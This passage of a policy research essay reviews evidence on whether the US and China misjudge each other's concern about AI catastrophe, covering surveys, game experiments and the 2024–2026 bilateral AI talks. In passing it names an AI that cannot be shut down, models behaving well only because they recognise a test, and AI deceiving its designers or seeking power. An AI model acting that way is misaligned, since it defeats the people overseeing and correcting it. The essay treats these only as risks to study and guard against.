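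Americans surveyed for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* put the chance that the two countries would cooperate on value alignment (making AI systems pursue human aims) at 48 percent on average. Their answers reflect beliefs about Chinese concern, but also about trust, trade and anything else that could affect cooperation. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. Most technical comparisons put the United States ahead, so many Americans seem to be wrong about something much easier to check than Chinese concern.

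A September 2026 Politico poll, which Goddard (2026) describes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, came closer to the dilemma. Sixty-three percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Whether slowing down means falling behind depends on what China does, so a respondent who expected China to slow down too might have answered differently. The published figures don't separate such people from those who would race anyway.

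The nearest thing to evidence of what AI experts think the other side believes is a few remarks in Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from American companies and universities. Participants who knew Chinese research communities said skepticism was widespread there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't think it was possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money."

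Field, Douglas and Krueger rightly call this evidence speculative. Weibo users aren't AI researchers, and someone can doubt an intelligence explosion while fearing some other catastrophe. The professor's remark also fits what participants said about academics in the West. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem, and others described universities where raising it could make a person look like a crank. An American who compared Chinese professors with people at OpenAI or Anthropic would find a large difference, but part of it would come from comparing universities with companies.

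Without a proper survey, nobody can say how far each country misjudges the other's concern about AI, or even whether Americans underestimate or overestimate how worried Chinese experts are. An essay from Tsinghua CISS claims that people often overlook China's openness to talks on AI safety. That is plausible, and Trump said something false about China in his remark about guardrails. But a few errors don't show that most officials make them. There are also no measurements showing that each side judges the other about right.

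Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) used surveys of elites and the public in both countries on a wide range of security issues. It found that the two sides saw both countries' basic traits very differently, and that people who thought their own country exceptional didn't necessarily look down on the other. The same approach could work for AI, although Chinese officials may be less willing to answer now than they were then.

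### How to run one

The survey questions have to mean the same thing in both countries. Reusing American wording, as Corvino and Li did for the Jamestown Foundation, doesn't guarantee this, because some terms don't translate literally. Describing an event would be safer than using a label. For example, a question could ask for the chance that, by 2050, an AI system its developers can't shut down will kill at least 10 million people. One translator would put the question into Chinese, and another, who hadn't seen the original, would translate it back. Respondents in each country would answer it, then estimate how people in the other country had answered.

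Respondents would also need to know which people they are being asked about. "China" could mean Xi, the regulator, DeepSeek or a professor in Beijing, and respondents would interpret it differently. The survey should ask for separate estimates for scientists, company leaders and officials, and it should question members of each group directly. Since a small doubt can be enough to start a race, respondents should guess what share of each group gives catastrophe almost no chance. The survey should also ask whether the other side would slow down if it expected the respondent's country to do so.

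Some Chinese respondents may think Americans talk about AI danger for reasons other than worry. A text from Tsinghua CISS calls the ability to get one's own definition of AI risk accepted as scientific consensus "a new form of power". Someone who agrees could say that Americans talk about catastrophe constantly but fear it very little. The survey would therefore need separate questions about how worried Americans are and how worried they claim to be.

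With 300 Chinese researchers, a true figure of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a gap of −25 points would be easy to detect. With only 50 officials, the margin would be almost 14 points. These margins assume that the people who reply resemble those who don't. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get their 25 interviews, and officials would probably be harder to recruit.

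Anonymity is difficult in a small field. Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, described employers only in general terms and let participants review their quotes before publication. These steps would protect one of thousands of doctoral students better than one of a dozen laboratory directors. Researchers can also measure sensitive opinions with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which respondents those are. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, and with 300 respondents the margin of error could easily be more than 20 points.

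Paying respondents for accurate guesses would help because people sometimes answer to support their side. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. An American who says that China has no guardrails might give a more careful estimate if paid for accuracy. Respondents should also state how sure they are. Lin and Ralston cite research by Jeffrey Friedman, who found that when national security officials considered statements 90 percent likely to be true, only 58 percent of them were.

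But paying respondents can make it harder to keep them anonymous, as it did with Corvino and Li's students. Donating to a charity of the respondent's choice might avoid the problem, and officials who can't accept money could agree to this arrangement more easily.

A reward for accurate guesses also leads people to predict survey answers instead of beliefs. If Chinese researchers hide their fears from pollsters, Americans who know this will win the reward by predicting calm answers. The measured gap between predictions and answers would then be zero, even though the Americans correctly believed that the Chinese were more worried than they said.

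### Leaders who can't be surveyed

Xi and Trump won't answer surveys, and their closest advisers probably won't either, but historians and political scientists have other ways to work out what leaders thought a rival believed.

People sometimes describe such beliefs directly in their memoirs, as Ken Alibek did when he recalled his suspicions of the Americans. But those suspicions also gave him an excuse for his work in the Soviet biological weapons program. Someone who helped run an AI race would have a similar reason to remember the other side as reckless, or to claim to have warned everyone.

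Archives are better because people wrote the documents at the time and usually for colleagues. But archives open decades later, so they are of little use to anyone deciding about AI now, and officials exaggerate to their superiors too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that in the early 1980s KGB stations abroad sent Moscow alarming reports about Western war preparations because Moscow had asked for them, even though the stations' own officers didn't believe them. A historian who found only the reports would think the officers were afraid. Intelligence estimates also don't show what the leader thought. Lin and Ralston cite the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who argues that leaders and intelligence agencies often judge adversaries differently.

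Interviews with advisers are quicker and let researchers ask exactly what they want to know, but the answers are secondhand. An adviser may attribute his own views to the leader, or may have seen the leader only in meetings where everyone had a reason to sound tough. Former officials speak more freely than serving ones but may have left because they disagreed.

Researchers can also code leaders' speeches. In one common method, a computer program classifies the verbs a leader uses for other people's actions as friendly or hostile, then subtracts the hostile share from the friendly share. A leader who uses 60 friendly verbs and 40 hostile ones scores 0.2, which suggests a mildly friendly view of the world. Researchers could score statements about whether a rival fears AI in the same way. But speechwriters choose many of the words, and Chinese state media often publish summaries of Xi's remarks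 instead of transcripts, so the scores would partly reflect the word choices of writers and editors. Unscripted remarks avoid the speechwriters but can be just as hard to code. For example, Trump's remarks about Chinese guardrails contradict each other, and a coder would have to decide whether he had changed his mind.

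## Experiments on perspective-taking, reassurance and racing

A survey could show that Americans misjudge how worried Chinese experts are about AI, but only an experiment could test whether learning the truth would make anyone more careful. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about AI catastrophe. The closest experiments test whether imagining a rival's view leads people to favor softer policies, whether costly signals build trust, and what makes people cut corners in a race.

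### Imagining the other side's view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States. They prompted some respondents to take the other country's perspective and looked at which policies people then preferred. The exercise had a significant effect, but often made people more inclined to escalate. According to Landau-Wells, respondents who saw the same action could become more or less inclined to escalate, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. According to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the exercise can also backfire when people think their identity or goals are under threat.

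Abbe warned that people imagine a rival's thoughts using what they already believe about that rival. Suppose a Chinese laboratory delays a model. One American thinks Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, so she imagines a nervous official and wants the United States to slow down too. Another thinks Chinese officials care only about winning, so he imagines an official covering up a technical failure and wants to press ahead. If both try harder to see things from Beijing's side, they may disagree even more.

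An average can hide opposite effects on different people. If 60 out of 100 people become 10 points less willing to escalate and the other 40 become 15 points more willing, the average doesn't change. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports from Chinese and American experimental data that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. Average support could fall even if the exercise makes the most suspicious people more aggressive.

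People can do this badly even when no rival is involved, as Landau-Wells found in her experiment with 839 Americans, described earlier. Participants who didn't find climate change or illegal immigration dangerous guessed the reasons of people who did. Their guesses fell within the plausible range less often than random answers would have. But their wrong guesses were closer to that range than random wrong guesses, which suggests that they had the wrong kind of person in mind. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't significantly help, and sharing their politics mattered less than sharing their sense of danger.

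The result supports Abbe's advice to find out what a rival thinks instead of imagining it. But climate change and immigration are familiar subjects on which most Americans have heard both sides, and Landau-Wells measured how well people guessed, not what they did afterward.

### Perspective-taking and party

Perspective-taking had a gentler effect in an American study by the political scientists Don Casler and Dylan Groves. They asked respondents whether the United States should ratify an invented but realistic treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some respondents first considered the treaty from the viewpoint of the leader of China or India.

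Across three waves and 6,292 respondents, the prompt raised support only modestly. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* attributes the whole effect to people with weak party attachments. This pattern held regardless of which country or issue respondents read about. In a *Journal of Politics* blog post about the study, Casler and Groves write that independents and moderate Republicans moved most. Democrats were more likely to support such agreements to begin with, and people with strong party loyalties hold more settled views.

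Further tests suggested that the prompt worked mainly by making respondents feel warmer toward the other country rather than by changing their strategic calculations. An American could therefore come to support an AI agreement with China without changing their mind about whether Chinese leaders fear catastrophe or would keep their word. Such support might not last if a Chinese laboratory did something alarming.

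The treaty study and the one by Kertzer and colleagues may have reached different results because they used different situations. People who imagine a foreign leader considering a treaty may think of the shared benefits of cooperating, while in a military dispute they are more likely to think of how the other side could take advantage of them. AI could resemble either situation, depending on whether an official is reading a proposal for joint safety tests or a report that a Chinese laboratory has caught up.

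### Does reassurance work between strangers?

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model of reassurance in the laboratory, using the two-round game described earlier. Each player knew their own type, benign or hostile, but not their partner's.

Yoder and Haynes tested how behavior changed with trust, meaning the chance that the partner was benign, and with the importance of the first round relative to the second. Players couldn't talk, so they could show good intentions only by cooperating in the first round.

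When trust is low and the first round has the right importance, cooperating in it should prove that a player is benign. Two benign players should then always cooperate in the second round.

Yoder and Haynes call their findings mixed. As Kydd expected, benign players recognized each other most often when the first round was neither trivial nor too risky. But the signals worked much less well than he expected. Even the best ones left benign players with considerable doubt, and pairs of them often failed to cooperate. Reassurance was also significantly harder when trust began low, although Kydd's model implies that a small enough first step can overcome any distrust.

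Leftover doubt can prevent cooperation even when a signal raises trust. With the payoffs in this game, a benign player should cooperate in the second round only if the partner is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If trust starts at 20 percent and a signal that ought to raise it to 100 raises it only to 45, the player still refuses to cooperate. Both players also have to be convinced. If seven benign players in ten believe the signal and act on it, two who meet will both cooperate only about half the time.

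Yoder and Haynes distinguish a signal that is good evidence from one that people believe. Quek found a similar gap in 2016 in experiments on resolve, meaning willingness to fight. According to HKU's summary, players assigned high resolve were more likely to pay to show it, but the players who saw them pay didn't back down, though the senders had expected them to. Likewise, an American company that gives up months of revenue to delay a model may wrongly expect Beijing to conclude that it is worried about catastrophe.

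The laboratory game made signals easier to read than they would be in an AI race. Each move was plainly cooperative or not, while a government may have to guess whether a rival delayed a model out of caution or because the model didn't work. It is discouraging that the players remained doubtful even in such simple conditions. But two governments, unlike the players, can meet many times, explain themselves and agree to inspections.

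### A race for a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analyzed the choices of 338 people they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

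A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 60 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent. (The researchers added the 10 percent group later.) Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

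The payoffs may help explain the first failure. These are a player's expected winnings in a nine-round race, assuming that the points for each round and the prize are in the same currency:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
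| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player needs only one Unsafe move to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and that move adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Much of the temptation to play Unsafe is therefore the same in every group. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player does better by always playing Unsafe than by always playing Safe, whatever the maximum risk.

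Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations and found that a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In their fullest analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83 percent for a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe. For example, this would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 65 percent.

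The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly higher for those with a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. They also acknowledge that each choice depends on everything that has happened so far in the game, so the figures don't prove that one move caused the next.

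### Private setbacks and shared disasters

In this race, a reckless player can beat a careful rival to the prize but can't cause the rival a setback, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries. The experiment therefore gives players no reason to care whether a rival fears a shared disaster, so it leaves out the question that matters most here.

It isn't clear how players would have behaved if they had shared the risk. Some might have held back because every Unsafe move would endanger them too. Others might have given up on caution after one Unsafe move by the rival, since it would no longer have kept them safe. Much depends on how much danger a second racer adds, as the race models showed.

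The researchers' analysis also does not measure what players believed about their opponents. It therefore cannot show whether someone who answered an Unsafe move with another had concluded that the opponent was reckless, or had no view of the opponent's character and simply did not want to lose.

The first round might have revealed more, because players chose before seeing any move. Those who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later. Some may have expected the opponent to choose Unsafe, while others may have wanted the extra points. Asking players beforehand what they expected would have helped separate the two groups.

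A player's initial expectation can affect the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han describe two strategies in which a player copies the opponent's last move. One starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two players who start with Safe stay safe throughout, while two who start with Unsafe cut corners until the end because neither ever sees a Safe move to copy. If they started with Unsafe only because each expected the other to do so, they would never see evidence that they had been wrong.

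### An arms race message from 2018

In 2018, GovAI researchers tested whether the way Americans heard about AI competition with China changed the policies they wanted. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT's release and was about military AI and surveillance, not losing control of advanced systems.

All respondents read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some also read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military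 AI, even if that risked a worse arms race, and whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking article contained the same warning of war but had no similar effect, so the warning alone can't explain the result. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the Hawking article's appeal to common humanity may have weakened its message. The result could also be due to chance. Testing three articles on two questions gave six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, at least one comparison would appear statistically significant about a quarter of the time, assuming the six are independent and using the usual 5 percent threshold.

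Respondents who read no article weakly agreed with both policies and mostly saw no conflict between them. A poll finding that Americans want to cooperate with China on AI therefore doesn't show that they want to slow down.

The experiment is dated, because Americans have heard much more about AI since then and Musk is now more divisive. It also varied what people read about the dangers of a race, not what they believed about China. Someone could turn against military investment after reading the Musk article and still think Chinese leaders didn't care about the danger.

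### Beliefs or moves?

These experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in whether anyone learned something true about the other side:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What people learned about the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kertzer and colleagues | Whether respondents imagined the rival's view | Nothing new |
| Casler and Groves | Whether respondents imagined a foreign leader's view | Nothing new |
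| Yoder and Haynes | Trust, and the importance of the first round | How likely the partner was to be benign, then its first move |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The maximum risk of a setback | The opponent's past moves, risk and progress |
| GovAI | The article respondents read | Nothing about Chinese concern |

The reassurance game offers the best evidence that players' beliefs about a rival affect their behavior separately from the rival's moves. Benign players with the same payoffs cooperated less when they had less reason to trust their partners. Initial trust should have had less effect if only incentives or the partner's observed behavior mattered. This supports the claim that well-meaning players can act badly because they believe a rival is hostile.

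Low trust in Yoder and Haynes's game was accurate, because the partner really was less likely to be benign, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a false belief is corrected. Players could also rely on the odds the researchers had set, while an American official who hears that most Chinese scientists fear AI catastrophe can doubt the survey, the scientists' sincerity or their influence on Xi.

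The race experiment suggests that people respond to what a rival has just done. It doesn't show that beliefs about the rival are unimportant, because it didn't measure them, and a rival's moves can change them. The two perspective-taking studies show that imagining another side's perspective is a poor substitute for having information about it.

The climate surveys described earlier remain the closest test of a correction, but their respondents didn't face a rival who might take advantage of them.

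Researchers could test a correction in a race as well. They could add a disaster to the AI race that wipes out both players' winnings, and vary how much each player stands to lose. Before the first move, they would ask players how many opponents they thought were worried and how likely their own opponent was to choose Unsafe. They would then tell half the players the true number of worried opponents. The results would directly support the misperception view if players who had been too pessimistic began to play Safe more often, and the incentives view if those players expected a careful opponent but raced anyway. A small correction might change nothing because it didn't lower a player's suspicion enough, so the researchers would need to try corrections of different sizes.

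### From volunteers to leaders

None of the participants in these experiments was choosing how fast a country should develop AI. A president making that choice could lose a war or cause a disaster, which is far worse than losing the small payment at stake in a laboratory. In the race experiment, 44 percent of the participants were South African and 11 percent were Polish.

Ordinary people may still be a better guide to leaders than they seem. In a 2022 review of 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, Kertzer found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested costly signals of resolve on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The signals worked on them as well as on the public, but how credible a member found a signal depended more on their general outlook on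 foreign policy than on their political or military experience. A signal of Chinese concern might similarly persuade one senator but not another who had received the same briefings.

Leaders also decide with advisers, which may make them harder to reassure. In a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less after new information. If committees treat evidence about a rival's fear of AI the same way, a National Security Council that initially believes China is reckless would need stronger evidence to change its mind than any one of its members would.

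People who know a subject well can still misjudge what others think about it. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, all conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, even though they were judging their own country, where opinion polls are public. They erred mostly because they relied on a stereotype, not because they assumed that others thought as they did.

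An official may change his mind and still not act on the new belief. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and a survey of nearly 500. Views on China were more varied than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many participants saw groupthink or "hawkflation," and about a quarter of those surveyed noted professional pressure. An official who privately decides that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI might keep recommending speed to protect his career. In an anonymous experiment, where his career would not be at risk, he would look like someone whose behavior had changed.

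The evidence on elites is also skewed. It comes from Israeli legislators and American professionals, and may not apply to officials in Beijing, where disagreeing with the leadership can bring punishment much worse than a lost promotion. Most of the signals tested were also about willingness to fight. A government that wants to show it fears AI catastrophe has to convince its rival that it would rather hold back, and a suspicious leader could take that for weakness.

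## Official and unofficial talks as a source of evidence

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI face to face several times since 2024, which gives each government a chance to learn how worried the other is. But each side chooses whom to send, what to discuss and what to publish afterward, so the talks mostly show what each is willing to let the other know.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

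The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. Diplomats can make either complaint without knowing how AI models are tested, so the two sides probably learned little about each other's precautions.

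That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary of the meeting included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, describes the agreement as a forerunner of this year's talks. The agreement is weak evidence of fear of misalignment, because even a leader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would not want a computer to start a nuclear war.

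Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Wong's *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying afterward that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". In September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments held what the Chinese Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though it was only the first under their trade consultations. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says it was chaired by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also led the trade talks. Trump and Xi then endorsed a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

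On November 19 the presidents met again in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour and that Trump also brought up Iran, oil shipments and American farmers, so there was probably little time to discuss AI.

### Two versions of each agreement

The governments published separate texts in September, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They can be compared with what each side reported after Shenzhen:

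| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose | To discuss risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| AI in Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI under human control, with no military limits named |

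Both governments put the dialogue and the incident channel in writing, so neither can easily deny having agreed to them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China, however, kept writing "AI". This difference is a reason for caution when only Washington reports that Xi has agreed to something.

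After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence, he said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much looser standard. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call for human control.

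Outsiders can't tell whether Xi agreed to more in private than he wanted to announce to his own army, or Bessent turned a general remark into a specific promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, a rule about weapons would be little evidence that he feared misalignment.

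### Did the November session take place?

Before the Shenzhen summit, reporters expected the next AI session to take place there. The Straits Times wrote of a "Shenzhen dialogue", and VOA expected talks around or during the summit. But EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments had not announced a separate date as of November 17. United Daily News gave the date as November 27 and reported that the two teams were working out the agenda and who would attend.

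The presidents' meeting probably didn't count as the session. Five days later, the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should discuss next, and its picture caption still described the next exchange as planned for November. It is unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th, or who attended if they did. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the September session within days, but a meeting of lower-ranking officials might go unannounced.

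Military talks that month were easier to trace. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), from early December, reports that a group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and another on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

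Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that tariff cuts and the trade truce were left for that meeting, but it mentioned no AI agreement waiting to be signed.

### Why understanding is harder to fake than concern

Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" would let each country keep developing AI and reduce the risks for its own reasons, without waiting for a treaty. The two sides would share some of what they know about testing and safeguards. Sheehan thinks trust between them is unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's "understanding" of the technology and its risks, not in its intentions.

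If a Chinese official says that China takes the risk of AI evading human control "very seriously", the statement is weak evidence of concern, because any official could say it. An American engineer could then ask how Chinese laboratories distinguish a safe model from one that is behaving well because it has recognized the test. Someone who had run such tests could describe which ones failed, what the false alarms looked like and what the laboratory changed, while a delegation that had only memorized a position would soon run out of answers.

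The conversation would be a signal of concern because acquiring the knowledge takes time and skilled people. A government that dismissed the risk would have little reason to make that effort just to impress foreigners, although it could bring in a few university experts instead.

The Americans would learn more from good answers than from bad ones. A Chinese engineer might say little because China had done no tests, because the results were secret, or because nobody had authorized her to speak. Americans who took her silence for ignorance could come home with a less accurate view of Chinese precautions than before.

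Sheehan doesn't claim that understanding a danger guarantees action against it. The staff of the Soviet biological weapons program understood their subject well and worked on the weapons anyway. Sheehan would combine evidence of the other side's understanding with an analysis of its interests to estimate what it might do. A good technical discussion could show that the other side has thought about the danger, which would help most with rivals who are wrongly suspected of ignorance.

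He also expects each side to learn from the other. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, while China has more experience running a national system of registration, testing and technical standards. Americans who asked how that system worked would learn whether it covered anything besides forbidden speech.

The talks so far have probably offered little of this. Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva, and the September session took place within a trade negotiation. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models before release would give officials their first chance at Sheehan's kind of conversation, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary didn't list that topic. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, quoted by VOA, has a more modest short-term goal, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them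 at home.

### Cheap talk, chips and lessons for a rival

A government can say it is concerned about AI whether or not it is. This weakens summit statements as evidence more than technical answers, for the reasons above. The same problem applies to statements about the dialogue itself. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, but a government could welcome such a pathway without fearing AI at all.

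Some critics worry more that China might bargain by offering to do more on safety if the United States sold it better chips. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want, because a government that adopts safety measures as a half-hearted concession won't do them well. Americans would also learn almost nothing about how much China feared deceptive models if it began testing for deception in return for chips, since its motive could simply be to get the chips.

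This problem is harder to avoid because the governments are discussing AI as part of a trade negotiation, in which Bessent and He also have to settle tariffs and farm exports. Either of them could exchange a promise on AI for something else without saying so.

A third worry is that the talks could help a rival build better AI. Learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning to create it. A detailed test of whether a model can design a new pathogen, for example, might show a less advanced laboratory which skills to train. Sheehan would judge each technique by how much it improves safety compared with how much it improves capability. One that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. If the details were too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

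Those percentages are illustrations, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. A small gain in capability may also matter more when the race is close. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If both are right, a narrower Chinese gap could make the talks harder to sustain when they might be needed most.

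### The chip rule of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centers in other countries, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent was therefore helping to restrict China's access to computing power while offering to share safety practices with it.

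Chinese officials could not tell from American chip controls how afraid the Americans were, since fear and rivalry can both lead to such controls. Bessent's explanation didn't clarify the motive. In the CNBC interview about keeping humans in control, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who suspected the United States of trying to contain China would have had no reason to change his mind after hearing this.

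In its November 12 editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published before the rule, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The newspaper still supported the dialogue.

The rule offers a small test of the bargaining objection. It showed Beijing that talking about safety had not led to any relief on chips, yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days later and discussed AI with him the day after that. This is weak evidence that Xi values the AI talks for their own sake, because he had other reasons to be friendly, including a trade truce that would expire on January 10, 2027.

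### What the scientists' talks have shown

In Track II dialogues, experts don't formally represent their governments, so they can talk more freely than officials. One such meeting, in Beijing, produced the 2024 statement on catastrophic risk that Andrew Yao and several Western scientists signed. The signatories also agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, or deceive its designers about its ability to do these things.

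These lines are much more specific than "human control", which could be read as a rule about drones. Chinese and Western scientists also signed the same text, so each group knew what the other had accepted, unlike with the presidents' separate summaries.

The statement shows that prominent scientists in both countries can describe misalignment in the same terms, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because the organizers invited people who were already interested in the danger. Senior Chinese scientists could sign it publicly, which also suggests that the authorities tolerated the subject, although tolerating a statement requires much less of a government than acting on it.

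Some of these experts have access to officials. On April 29, 2026, Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and the AI scientist Zeng Yi spoke by video to a panel on Capitol Hill at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation, with the US-based researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Wong describes the discussion as informed and engaging. It reached at least one American senator directly, though Sanders needed little persuading.

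There are hints that what is said in unofficial talks reaches the Chinese government too. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke with a leading Track II participant and with people involved in the official negotiations. But that shows only that one commentator spoke to both groups.

Human control of nuclear decisions is the best candidate for an idea that leaders adopted from unofficial talks. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began meeting on military AI in 2019, and participants in such talks had discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command before Biden and Xi made their statement. But the Pentagon had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, so the Americans may not have needed to get the idea from unofficial talks. No public document shows that a Track II dialogue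 changed what Trump or Xi believes about the other's fear of catastrophe.

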